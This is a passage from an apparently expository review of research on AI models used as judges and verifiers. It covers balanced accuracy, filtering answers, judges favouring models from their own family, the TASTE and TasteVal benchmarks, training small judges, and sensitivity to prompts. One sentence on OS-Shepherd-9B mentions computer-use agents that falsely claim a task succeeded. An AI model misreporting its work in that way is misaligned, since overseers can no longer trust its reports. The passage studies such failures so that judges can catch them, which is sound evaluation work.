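This strategy can also do worse than chance. If a question has three answer options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it never accepts a correct answer. It rejects a wrong answer only when the generator picked the other wrong option, which happens half the time, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, the verifier and generator rarely pick the same wrong answer, and balanced accuracy is 44%. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% on hard reasoning questions, some of which have three options, but not on the ten-option questions.

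The results on the medium problems fit an earlier finding in *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) that a judge's performance changes significantly depending on whether it can answer the question itself. But the easy problems show that a judge that can answer the question may still miss another model's error.

This implies that proprietary judges' greater ability to solve problems should help them most, compared with open-weight judges, on problems of medium difficulty for which they have no reference answer. A judge with a reference answer doesn't need to solve the problem, which may be why the best open-weight judges tied with GPT-4.5 in the tests by Han and colleagues. A smaller model can also be better at solving problems than a larger one. Qwen3-32B solved more of the hard problems than Qwen2.5-72B, an older model with more than twice the parameters.

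### When a 7-billion-parameter verifier can replace GPT-4o

Developers often use a verifier as a filter. They sample many answers from a generator, discard those the verifier rejects and use the rest. If a share g of the answers to a problem is correct, the share after filtering is

g × TPR / (g × TPR + (1 − g)(1 − TNR))

Suppose a weak generator is right half the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and rejects 70% of its wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises the share that are correct from 50% to 75%. If a strong generator is right 90% of the time, and the verifier accepts 98% of its correct answers but rejects only 20% of its wrong ones, the share rises from 90% to 92%.

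Zhou and colleagues measured this gain with 64 answers per math problem, using either GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier. GPT-4o's advantage nearly disappeared on easy problems, on the hardest problems, and on answers by strong generators. In these cases, neither verifier produced a gain of more than about 10 points. Easy problems leave few errors to remove, and on the hardest ones even GPT-4o has trouble distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. With strong generators, both verifiers miss most of the errors. On reasoning questions answered by the strongest generator, Qwen2.5-7B caught more errors than GPT-4o, though both caught fewer than half. GPT-4o still had slightly higher balanced accuracy because it accepted more of the correct answers.

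The stronger verifier did help outside these cases. On problems that were hard but not among the hardest, GPT-4o had a clearly higher balanced accuracy, and filtering with it left a much better set of answers. Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring both verifiers on a small labeled sample and paying for the larger one only if the gap is wide. Their cost estimates assume that GPT-4o uses 100 billion parameters per token, which is a guess because OpenAI has not published the number.

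Filtering answers with a verifier helped generators of low to middling ability most. On 181 fairly easy math problems, Gemma 2 27B led Gemma 2 9B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Across whole subject areas, filtering typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator. A developer may therefore gain more by pairing a cheap generator with a good verifier than by buying a better generator.

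A tie between a small open-weight judge and a proprietary one may therefore mean that they are equally good or equally unhelpful. Distinguishing these cases requires the judges' balanced accuracy, not just the gap between them. The study also can't show whether open-weight or proprietary judges are better today, because GPT-4o was its only proprietary model and the best open-weight models are now far stronger than any of the 15.

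### Research proposals, where nobody has the answer key

Zhou and colleagues could compare solving with judging because every problem had a known answer. Many important questions don't have one, such as which research idea deserves months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

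Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing them with a partner. At the start they agreed with other researchers 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Among scores that researchers were strongly confident of after discussion, agreement rose to 68%. The final set of 92 pairs also requires the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree with its labels 77% of the time.

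Claude Fable 5 came closest to the experts, at 60%. The other 18 models scored between about 41% and the high 50s, which is consistent with guessing. Fable 5's lead over them is weak evidence of skill. On 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 19 models guessing independently would be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5's improvement from 48% to 60% when allowed more reasoning is some evidence that it did more than guess. It improved by the same amount when scoring proposals one at a time, but this isn't independent confirmation because it used the same 92 pairs. The evidence that Fable 5 did worse than the experts is stronger, with a gap of about 2.5 standard errors.

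Newer models did not clearly do better than older ones. Claude Opus 5, one of the newest in the test, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, both scored within the margin of error of chance.

Baig and colleagues identified two causes of failure. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points, but the test covered only 18 pairs, so the gain was about three more correct choices.

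The labels may also be wrong, so a model that disagrees with them might occasionally be right. Anthropic acknowledges that the true answer is unclear when people disagree, so the benchmark keeps cases where they agree. A reader commenting on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web.

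Models do much better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) relative to the best human expert on each task, meaning that it needed less than half the compute to reach the same result. In *TasteVal*, a model can use an experiment to correct a bad guess, whereas in *TASTE* it has a single chance to predict someone's opinion. The two tests measure different skills, so a model that is good at research may not predict experts' preferences well. Liu and colleagues similarly report that agents' ability to recognize when not to act is largely independent of their ability to complete tasks.

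*TASTE* gives no reason to choose a proprietary judge over an open-weight one for this kind of work. The results of the open-weight Kimi K3 were statistically indistinguishable from chance, as were those of every proprietary model except Fable 5. The paper also doesn't show that the two kinds of judge are equal, because a test with 92 pairs can reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points between two judges that disagree on half the pairs.

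### Do judges favor models like themselves?

Every proposal in *TASTE* had the same author, but most judges compare answers by different models, some of them related to the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges score similar models higher. Nine open-weight judges graded the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which made it possible to measure their true accuracy and identify the mistakes they shared.

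Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues therefore use a similarity measure with the same form as Cohen's kappa. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, given the probabilities each model assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. A positive value means the models agree more than expected from their accuracy.

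All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. More accurate models also tend to resemble strong judges, so Goel and colleagues computed the correlation between score and similarity after removing the effect of accuracy:

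| Family | Smallest judge | Larger judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B, 0.60 | 32B, 0.43; 72B, 0.42 |
| Llama | 3.1 8B, 0.65 | 3.1 70B, 0.45; 3.3 70B, 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B, 0.65 | 27B, 0.65 |

The bias appears weaker in the larger Qwen and Llama judges, but not in the larger Gemma judges. With 39 models per judge, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the trend with size is only suggestive. A weaker bias in larger judges would make sense, because a judge that knows more makes fewer mistakes that the models it grades could also make.

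Much of this apparent favoritism may come from shared mistakes. A judge that has learned a false claim will accept an answer that repeats it, even when nothing identifies the author, so hiding the author's name wouldn't help. A correct reference answer should help, and so should a judge that makes different mistakes. Such a judge may become harder to find, since Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

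The mix of models that wrote the answers can therefore bias a comparison between judges. A judge that grades many answers from related models will see more of the errors it tends to miss, so it will be less accurate. A fair test of an open-weight judge against a proprietary one would use answers from models related to neither, or give both judges the same share of answers from related models. Goel and colleagues tested no proprietary judges, so the size of the effect in those is unknown.

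### GPT-5.5's shrinking lead

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a proprietary model family. It measures whether a model offers useful help that the user has not asked for. In its hardest part, the user says that a task is finished, and the model has to add something valuable based on an earlier detail. For example, when a user signs off before loading a car for an event, a good reply suggests packing in reverse order of installation, so that the first things needed come out first.

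OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the grading criteria and judged the replies, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, came first. To check for favoritism, Harfi and colleagues had two other judges regrade seven models on 50 dialogues. The table shows GPT-5.5's lead over the second-best model on the hardest part.

| Judge | Access | GPT-5.5's lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | proprietary, same family | 25.5 points |
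| Claude Opus 4.7 | proprietary, other family | 8.2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight, other family | 5.0 points |

GPT-5.5 stayed in first place, but its lead fell by more than two-thirds. The drop is consistent with GPT-5.4 favoring its own family but doesn't prove it. The new judges may have been more lenient toward all the models, which would also narrow the gap. Claude and Kimi models were among the seven, so each new judge also scored a model from its own family. And 50 dialogues contain only about 48 items of this type, so leads of 5 or 8 points could be mostly chance. But all three judges used the criteria that GPT-5.4 had written, and if those criteria favor the way GPT-5.5 answers, even the smaller leads are too large.

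People agreed exactly with GPT-5.4's verdicts on 29 of the 45 items they checked, and only three verdicts were complete reversals between pass and fail. This supports the judge in general, but the published figures don't break down agreement by the model being graded, so they can't show whether GPT-5.4 was too generous to GPT-5.5. A team using only GPT-5.4 would have picked the same winner as one using the open-weight Kimi judge, but would have thought the winner's lead was five times as large.

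### Legal research and the direction of errors

Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, report no same-family leniency. Before grading AI answers to legal research questions, they compared three proprietary judges with three attorneys on 341 yes-or-no criteria, drawn from 45 answers. Each judge agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict at least as well as the attorneys agreed with each other:

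| Judge | Agreement | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.4% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 3.2% | 10.3% |

Each judge agreed with the attorneys least often on answers by its own company's models. This doesn't rule out leniency, because a judge that was either too generous or too strict with those answers would disagree with the attorneys more often. Strictness is more likely for Gemini and Claude, since most of their errors were wrong rejections. GPT-5.4's errors were more balanced, so the direction is unclear. To show whether a judge was lenient, Drozdov and colleagues would need to report wrong acceptances separately for each model family.

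Even if the result holds, it doesn't necessarily conflict with *ProactBench*. The attorneys wrote the legal criteria, so a judge mostly had to check whether an answer contained specific points. In *ProactBench*, an AI wrote the criteria, and the judge had to decide whether an unrequested suggestion was useful, which leaves more room for tastes the judge shares with a model to affect the score. Human-written criteria may therefore make it safer to use a judge from the same family as one of the models being evaluated. The legal study had no open-weight judge, so it can't show whether such a judge would be more neutral.

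A better test has judges from two families grade the same answers and compares their grades with human labels. It measures how much more the first judge overrates answers from a model in its own family than answers from an unrelated model, then subtracts the second judge's difference for the same two models. This removes any effect of one model's answers being easier to overrate.

The ProfBench figures allow a rough version of this test. The excess leniency of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was 0.5 points greater for o3, also from OpenAI, than for xAI's Grok 4. When the judge was the open-weight Kimi K2, which is related to neither model, the difference was 2.4 points. GPT-4.1 therefore favored o3 by 1.9 points less than Kimi K2 did. The standard error of that gap is nearly 3 points if the errors are independent, so the data show no favoritism by the proprietary judge but don't rule out a bias of a few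 points.

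## Small trained judges against large untrained ones

Most of the judges compared so far were general-purpose models that received only a prompt. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further to judge. If this lets a model with 4 or 9 billion parameters match one many times larger, size matters much less than the results for untrained judges suggest. But the small model may learn how one group of labelers votes and little about which answers are good.

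### How developers train a judge

Training starts from a set of questions, each with one or two answers and a verdict that the developer treats as true. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model example judgments and adjusts its parameters to make those judgments more probable. A stronger "teacher" model often writes the judgments, and the developer keeps the ones that reach the right verdict. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also describes direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the discarded judgments as well, training the model to favor a judgment with the right verdict over one with the wrong one.

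Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher. The model writes many judgments of the same pair, and each one earns a reward if its verdict is right. In a common method called GRPO, the developer then computes

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and makes judgments with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Suppose the model writes 32 judgments and 24 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right judgment has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all 32 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

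If a judge's position bias is so strong that it always picks the first answer, it is right every time in one order and wrong every time in the other, so comparing rewards within either order teaches it nothing. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having the judge write 16 judgments in each order and comparing rewards across all 32 as well as within each order. The always-first judge then gets an advantage of 1 when the first answer is better and −1 when it isn't. More simply, *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward that the judge gets only if it is right in both orders.

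### The first trained judges

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four early judges fine-tuned from Llama models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Their developers had reported results close to those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, mostly on test sets built like the judges' training data. Huang and colleagues ran the judges on each other's test sets and on tests that none of the developers had made.

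| Test | Source of labels | Trained judge | Its score | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's own, accuracy | GPT-4 | JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM's own, accuracy | people | PandaLM 7B | 69.0% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J's own, agreement | people | Auto-J 13B | 53.6% | 56.9% |
| Prometheus's own, correlation | GPT-4 | Prometheus 13B | 0.864 | 0.742 |
| MT-Bench, accuracy | people | all four | 48.7% to 55.2% | 66.9% |
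| LLMBar's misleading pairs, accuracy | benchmark | all four | 16.5% to 46.8% | 64.2% to 76.6% |

Prometheus was the only trained judge that clearly beat GPT-4 on its own test, and GPT-4 had supplied the labels for both that test and Prometheus's training. Prometheus had therefore learned to reproduce GPT-4's grades, which isn't the same as grading well. Two of the other judges' own tests used human labels, and GPT-4 was ahead on both.

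The trained judges did much worse on tests unlike their training data. On LLMBar's misleading pairs, all four scored below the 50% expected from guessing. They also performed poorly with a new format. Prometheus was trained to score single answers, and its accuracy on JudgeLM's pairs was 24.6% when it had to pick a winner directly. Its accuracy rose to 54.2% when it scored each answer separately and the researchers compared the scores.

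Huang and colleagues argued that fine-tuning had turned these models into classifiers for one task. To check this, they trained DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model that assigns categories and can't write a judgment, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test and 72.3% on PandaLM's, about as well as the judges. If a model that can't write judgments can match a judge on a test, a high score on that test is weak evidence of judging ability. DeBERTa scored only 31.7% on Auto-J's test, so the argument doesn't apply equally well to all four judges.

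Trained judges can still be useful despite these results. Huang and colleagues matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost by using a trained judge first and sending only its least confident verdicts to GPT-4. The small judges were built on models that are weak by current standards, so the study can't show whether training a better small model has the same drawbacks.

### Fitting a judge to 17 sources of labels

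Cao and colleagues ran a newer version of this experiment. They fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 judges and Llama 4 Scout on the roughly 35,000 training labels from their 17 datasets, then tested them on the 11,765 held-out pairs. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Method | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
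| Untrained | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuned, 256 labels per source | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Reweighted, 256 labels per source | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| Prompt listing six attributes | 66.8% | 68.1% | 73.3% | 68.1% |
| Reweighted, all labels | 69.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 72.0% |
| Fine-tuned, all labels | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 68.5% |

Fine-tuned on all the labels, the 4B judge scored 2.1 points higher than the untrained 27B judge, a gap of more than three standard errors. It also matched Kimi-K3, which has 700 times as many parameters and scored 72.7% without training. With only 256 labels per source, fine-tuning barely helped the Qwen judges and made Scout worse.

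Reweighting works much better with few labels because it leaves the model unchanged and fits only a formula that turns its 87 attribute comparisons into a verdict:

P(A is better) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here d is positive if the judge finds more of an attribute in answer A and negative if it finds more in B. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a probability. The training labels determine only the weights w and the constant b.

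Suppose A is more concise and B more detailed, so d is 1 for conciseness and −1 for detail. With weights of 0.4 for conciseness and 1.2 for detail, and no constant, the sum is −0.8 and the chance that A is better is 31%. Swapping the weights raises it to 69%. The values of d are the same in both cases, but the labelers value conciseness and detail differently. Real datasets also differ in this way, as longer answers tend to win in Nectar, a collection of AI preferences, and tend to lose in a benchmark based on correct answers.

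The drawback is that 87 attributes in two orders require 174 model calls for every pair. Using only the six attributes with the largest weights cuts this to 12 calls and lowers accuracy by about a point. Cao and colleagues also tried listing those six attributes in the judge's prompt and letting it weigh them. This helped every judge, but only the 27B judge improved as much as it did with reweighting the same six attributes.

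These gains show that small judges can learn what a given source of labels rewards. They are weaker evidence of general ability, because the test pairs came from the same 17 sources as the training pairs. MT-Bench has only 80 questions but supplied 3,100 of the labeled pairs, so most of its test pairs probably share a question with the training pairs, unless the researchers split the data by question. Reweighting alone made several judges almost perfect on the RM-Bench pairs, and Cao and colleagues attribute this to clear differences in style between the right and wrong answers. A judge can use such differences to choose the right answer without working out which one is correct.

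The comparison with Kimi-K3 was also uneven, because the small judge had seen thousands of labels and Kimi-K3 had seen none. Reweighting improved all 21 judges in the study, by 5.5 points on average, so Kimi-K3 would have moved ahead again if it had also been reweighted.

### Reinforcement learning at 7 to 70 billion parameters

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on 22,000 pairs of answers that needed no human votes. For chat questions, they had a model answer a distorted version of the question and treated that answer as the worse one. For math problems, the worse answer was one with a wrong result. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last two rows count a verdict only if the judge was right with the answers in both orders, so guessing would score about 25.

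| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | J1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | J1 70B | o1-mini (proprietary) | DeepSeek-R1 671B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 65.7 | 68.0 |
| PPE, correctness | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 | 71.3 | 76.5 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 87.1 | 90.6 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.7 | 80.8 | 88.6 |
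| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 69.3 | 62.9 | 71.7 |

Training improved the 8B model on every test, but the untrained 70B model still beat it on four of the six. The two tied on RewardBench, but Whitehouse and colleagues had used that benchmark to choose which version of J1 to report, so the tie may overstate how well the 8B model judges. J1 8B was clearly better only on RM-Bench. J1 70B beat OpenAI's o1-mini on five tests, some narrowly, but DeepSeek-R1, which had no training in judging, beat J1 70B on five. The only figures for GPT-4o are on PPE, where it predicted human preferences better than J1 8B (67.1% against 60.3%) but did slightly worse on correctness (57.6% against 59.2%).

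J4R is a 7-billion-parameter judge for reasoning problems, trained on about 10,000 pairs. It averaged 50.4% over three benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o at 47.2% but far behind o3-mini at 70.7% and o1 at 76.6%. Two of the benchmarks may put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because they pair one of its own right answers with one of its wrong ones. It sometimes gets these questions wrong, and it may repeat the same mistake as a judge. On the third benchmark, where weaker models wrote the answers, GPT-4o led J4R by 50.9% to 49.1%.

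The J4R experiments show that the training method matters. The starting model scored 49.1% on JudgeBench. Fine-tuning on judgments by a Llama teacher lowered this to 42.9%, and DPO lowered it to 46.6%. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 52.0%, and the version that compares rewards across both orders raised it to 56.9%. A small judge also needs little enough computing to run repeatedly. Four J4R verdicts take about as much computing as one from CompassJudger-32B, and a majority vote of four scored 62.0%, compared with 54.6% for the larger judge. Specializing lowered accuracy on conversation, where agreement with people on one test of helpfulness and harmlessness fell from 83.3% to 77.8%.

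*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TIR-Judge, a judge trained to write and run code. In one example, a user asks for a letter written all in capitals in which O appears at least 40 times. Untrained Qwen3-8B counted 23 and 20 in the two answers and chose the second. TIR-Judge, built on the same model, ran a short program that counted 58 and 60, and also found that the second answer was not all in capitals. Giving Qwen3-8B the same tool without training hardly changed its average on PPE's correctness tests, from 65.5% to 65.7%, while training raised it to 75.7%.

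That is close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 74.8% without tools and 78.0% with them. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several answers, the 8B TIR-Judge averaged 73.4%, between Claude Opus 4 at 76.5% and GPT-4.1 at 69.7%. It beat Claude Opus 4 by 9 points on math but trailed it by 18 on factual accuracy. TIR-Judge can check a calculation by running code, but neither code nor 26,000 training pairs can supply most of the facts a larger model has learned.

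### A trained judge for computer-use agents

Judges of computer-use runs offer a more practical comparison, because the proprietary ones were clearly ahead but expensive. Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd-9B from Qwen3.5-9B. They had several strong judges grade a large collection of runs, kept the runs on which almost all the judges agreed, and fine-tuned the small model on those 97,000 judgments. They then used reinforcement learning, concentrating on runs in which the agent falsely claims success.

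Accuracy on the 1,019 human-labeled runs rose from 76.7% to 86.1%, matching the average of the 17 proprietary judges in the study. That is below the most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8 (89.7%), but judging the whole set cost $1.36 instead of about $100.

On the hard runs, most of OS-Shepherd-9B's improvement came from rejecting more runs. The share of failures it caught rose from 14% to 58%, while the share of successes it accepted fell from 98% to 66%. Its balanced accuracy rose only from 55.9% to 61.9%. The untrained Qwen3.5-397B had 67.9%, so it may be better at telling successes from failures on these runs, even though OS-Shepherd-9B has the higher plain accuracy. With so few runs, the 6-point gap in balanced accuracy between the two models could be chance.

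The strictness carried over to three benchmarks built by other groups, each with its own human-written program for checking success. The two OS-Shepherd models were the best open-weight judges on two of them and close to the leading proprietary judges on the third. These results are better evidence than results on a held-out split of the training data, because neither the tasks nor the labels came from the same source as that data.

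### The benchmark can decide the winner

The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of judges trained by different groups. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran trained and untrained open-weight judges on the same tests. One of these, RMB, combines accuracy at picking the better of two answers with accuracy at picking the best of several.

| Judge | Trained to judge | RewardBench | RMB | JudgeBench |
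|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | yes | 93.3 | 65.5 | 50.7 |
| CompassJudger-1 32B | yes | 86.2 | 77.6 | 62.3 |
| CompassJudger-2 7B | yes | 91.0 | 73.9 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | no | 84.7 | 75.6 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 85.2 | 78.2 | 59.7 |

Skywork-Critic, the larger judge, leads CompassJudger-1 by 7 points on RewardBench but trails it by 12 on RMB. Without RewardBench, the other two tests together favor the smaller judge. Zhang and colleagues say that many models have overfitted to RewardBench, which is old and covers few situations. The untrained models' results are consistent with this, since they score lowest on RewardBench but have the top score on each of the other two tests.

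The same problem affects Zhang and colleagues' own result. CompassJudger-2 7B averages 72.1 over four benchmarks, slightly more than the 71.9 of Qwen3-235B, a model over 30 times its size. But the smaller model beats Qwen3-235B only on RewardBench and trails by 1 to 3 points on the other three, though Qwen3-235B helped produce the labels for one of those.

JudgeBench may not be a clean test for CompassJudger-2 either, because the judge's training data may include some of the same questions. That data included graded answers to questions from MMLU, a large exam-style test. Zhang and colleagues cite the MMLU-Pro paper for MMLU, and JudgeBench also took questions from MMLU-Pro.

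### Whether size still matters after training

If training could replace size, large and small judges with the same training would score about the same. The table shows the larger model's lead in points before and after training.

| Judges and test | Lead before training | Lead after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B and 27B, pairs from Cao and colleagues | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| CompassJudger-2 7B and 32B, average of four tests | 13.6 | 1.2 |
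| OS-Shepherd 9B and 35B, all runs | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| J1 8B and 70B, human preferences | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| J1 8B and 70B, RM-Bench | 15.5 | 9.3 |
| J1 8B and 70B, correctness | 11.0 | 13.7 |
| J1 8B and 70B, JudgeBench | 16.3 | 18.0 |

The larger model's lead usually shrinks, but partly for reasons other than judging ability. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.2% on JudgeBench in Zhang and colleagues' tests but 38.9% in the J4R experiments, which used another prompt. Part of CompassJudger-2 7B's gain probably came from learning to answer in the required way, which its larger sibling could already do. OS-Shepherd-35B is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so it is the smaller of the two by active parameters.

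In J1, training didn't shrink the 70B model's lead on the two tests that depend most on working out which answer is correct. The 70B model was also a newer Llama release, which may explain some of its lead, but not why training failed to reduce it. A likely explanation is that small models can quickly learn how labelers weigh length, tone or unverified claims of success, but still can't solve problems that were too hard for them before training.

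### How trained judges age

A trained judge will have to grade answers from models newer than those whose answers it was trained on. Singh and colleagues simulated this with competition math problems. They paired right and wrong answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and did the same with newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained three models with 8 or 24 billion parameters, using fine-tuning, DPO and a combination of the two. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders of presentation.

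All nine judges trained on the older models' answers were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. This drop alone doesn't prove that the judges were outdated, because Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators' errors are harder for any verifier to catch. The better evidence is that judges trained on the newer answers beat the older judges on the same test in all nine cases, by at most 2 points with fine-tuning alone and by 4 to 7 points with DPO.

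Retrained judges mostly kept their ability to grade the older answers, with changes between −3.3 and +2.1 points. Developers may not have to train a new judge from scratch. When Singh and colleagues further trained the outdated DPO judges on newer answers, two of the three came within a point of a judge trained only on those answers.

In 17 of 18 comparisons, the trained judges were less accurate on questions they had never seen than on new answers to questions from their training set. The gap reached 10.2 points and was generally widest for the largest model. A judge trained on a math problem may simply have memorized the result, and a larger model can memorize more.

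A small trained judge costs less per verdict than a large untrained one, but its owner has to keep collecting labeled answers from new models, and its published accuracy may overstate how well it will do on new questions. Users of a proprietary judge don't have to collect those labels, but its accuracy can also change when the provider replaces the model.

### What would show general judging ability

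The most informative test would withhold a whole source of labels. One could train the 4B judge on 16 of the 17 datasets from Cao and colleagues, test it on the remaining one, and repeat for each dataset. If its 9-point gain came mostly from learning what each source rewards, most of the gain would disappear. If the judge still matched the untrained 27B model and Kimi-K3, it would have learned something more general. The test questions should also be new, and the answers should come from models released after the training data.

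The large judge should get the same labels as the small one, at least through reweighting. Otherwise, the small judge may score higher only because it was trained on them. The comparison should also include a simple classifier such as DeBERTa. If the classifier does about as well as the trained judge, the test is too easy to show anything about judgment.

A general judge should also change its verdicts when the criteria change. Huang and colleagues found that two of the early judges did about equally well whether or not their prompts named the quality they were meant to assess, which suggests that the judges ignored the instruction. Later judges vary in this respect. When Zhang and colleagues told judges to prefer the more detailed of two correct answers, a 32B judge called RISE lost 10.7 points on one part of RewardBench, while CompassJudger-2 was less affected.

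Among the judges of text, J1 comes closest to passing such a test, because its training used no labels from the benchmarks. Only one of the five subjects in PPE's correctness score, a set of math problems, shares its source with J1's training data. The 8B judge gained 7 to 9 points on math and general knowledge, but only 1 to 3 on graduate-level science, programming and following precise instructions. The 70B judge, trained on the same 22,000 pairs, improved more broadly, gaining at least 4.7 points on every subject.

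## How the prompt and answer format change the ranking of judges

Researchers usually give every judge in a comparison the same prompt. This looks fair, but the prompt may suit one judge better than another. For two judges A and B that share a prompt,

lead of A over B = (skill of A − skill of B) + (fit of A − fit of B)

where skill is a judge's average accuracy over many reasonable prompts, and fit is the difference between that average and its accuracy with this prompt. Suppose A scores 74% and B 72% with one prompt, and A scores 71% and B 75% with another. B is a point better on average, but a study that used only the first prompt would report a 2-point lead for A. A prompt developed on one model tends to fit that model, because its developers kept the wording that worked best there.

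### The template that GPT-4.1 helped choose

In ProfBench, Wang and colleagues tried several templates with GPT-4.1 as the judge and then used the best one for every model. The same early experiments led to the one-token limit for judges that don't reason.

Prompt fit could easily explain GPT-4.1's narrow first place among the one-token judges. Its overall score was only 0.2 points above Kimi K2's and varied by up to 0.2 points between runs. But prompt fit can't explain why Kimi K2 agreed with the experts more often than GPT-4.1, since any advantage from the template went to GPT-4.1. Nor does it explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place among the reasoning judges, because Gemini was not used to choose the template. GPT-4.1 nano also did badly with the template, despite coming from the same family as GPT-4.1. Measuring the size of the effect would require running the rejected templates on the other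 judges.

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) measured this kind of advantage directly in embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others with their default prompts was enough to change the ranking. When the other models got their worst prompts instead, every model in the study could reach first place, including one that had been last. The size of the effect may differ for judges.

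### Rewording the same instruction

Even small changes in wording alter some verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges with reworded prompts, such as "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO". Across the judges, rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, after subtracting the disagreement between identical runs. Agreement fell most for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, about three times as much as on the next most affected task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) therefore treats the judge as a combination of model and prompt. It tested two equivalent templates on only ten questions, and the majority verdict over 20 trials changed for several of them.

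Accuracy is usually more stable than individual verdicts. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that a new prompt moved about 30% of scores by one point but left agreement with people largely unchanged. Such changes can cancel out. If a judge changes 20 of 100 verdicts, ten from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, its accuracy stays the same.

Rewording the judging prompt can still change the ranking of the models being judged. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked four models using five paraphrases of the same prompt. Agreement with people barely changed, but on a question-answering task the rank correlation between prompts was only 0.18. Excluding ties, two prompts ordered a given pair of models the same way about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random orderings. Each task had only 100 samples, so the models may have been nearly tied already.

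### 240 judge designs

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) made the most systematic comparison of prompts and formats in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* They combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales into 120 judge designs, and used each to rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7.

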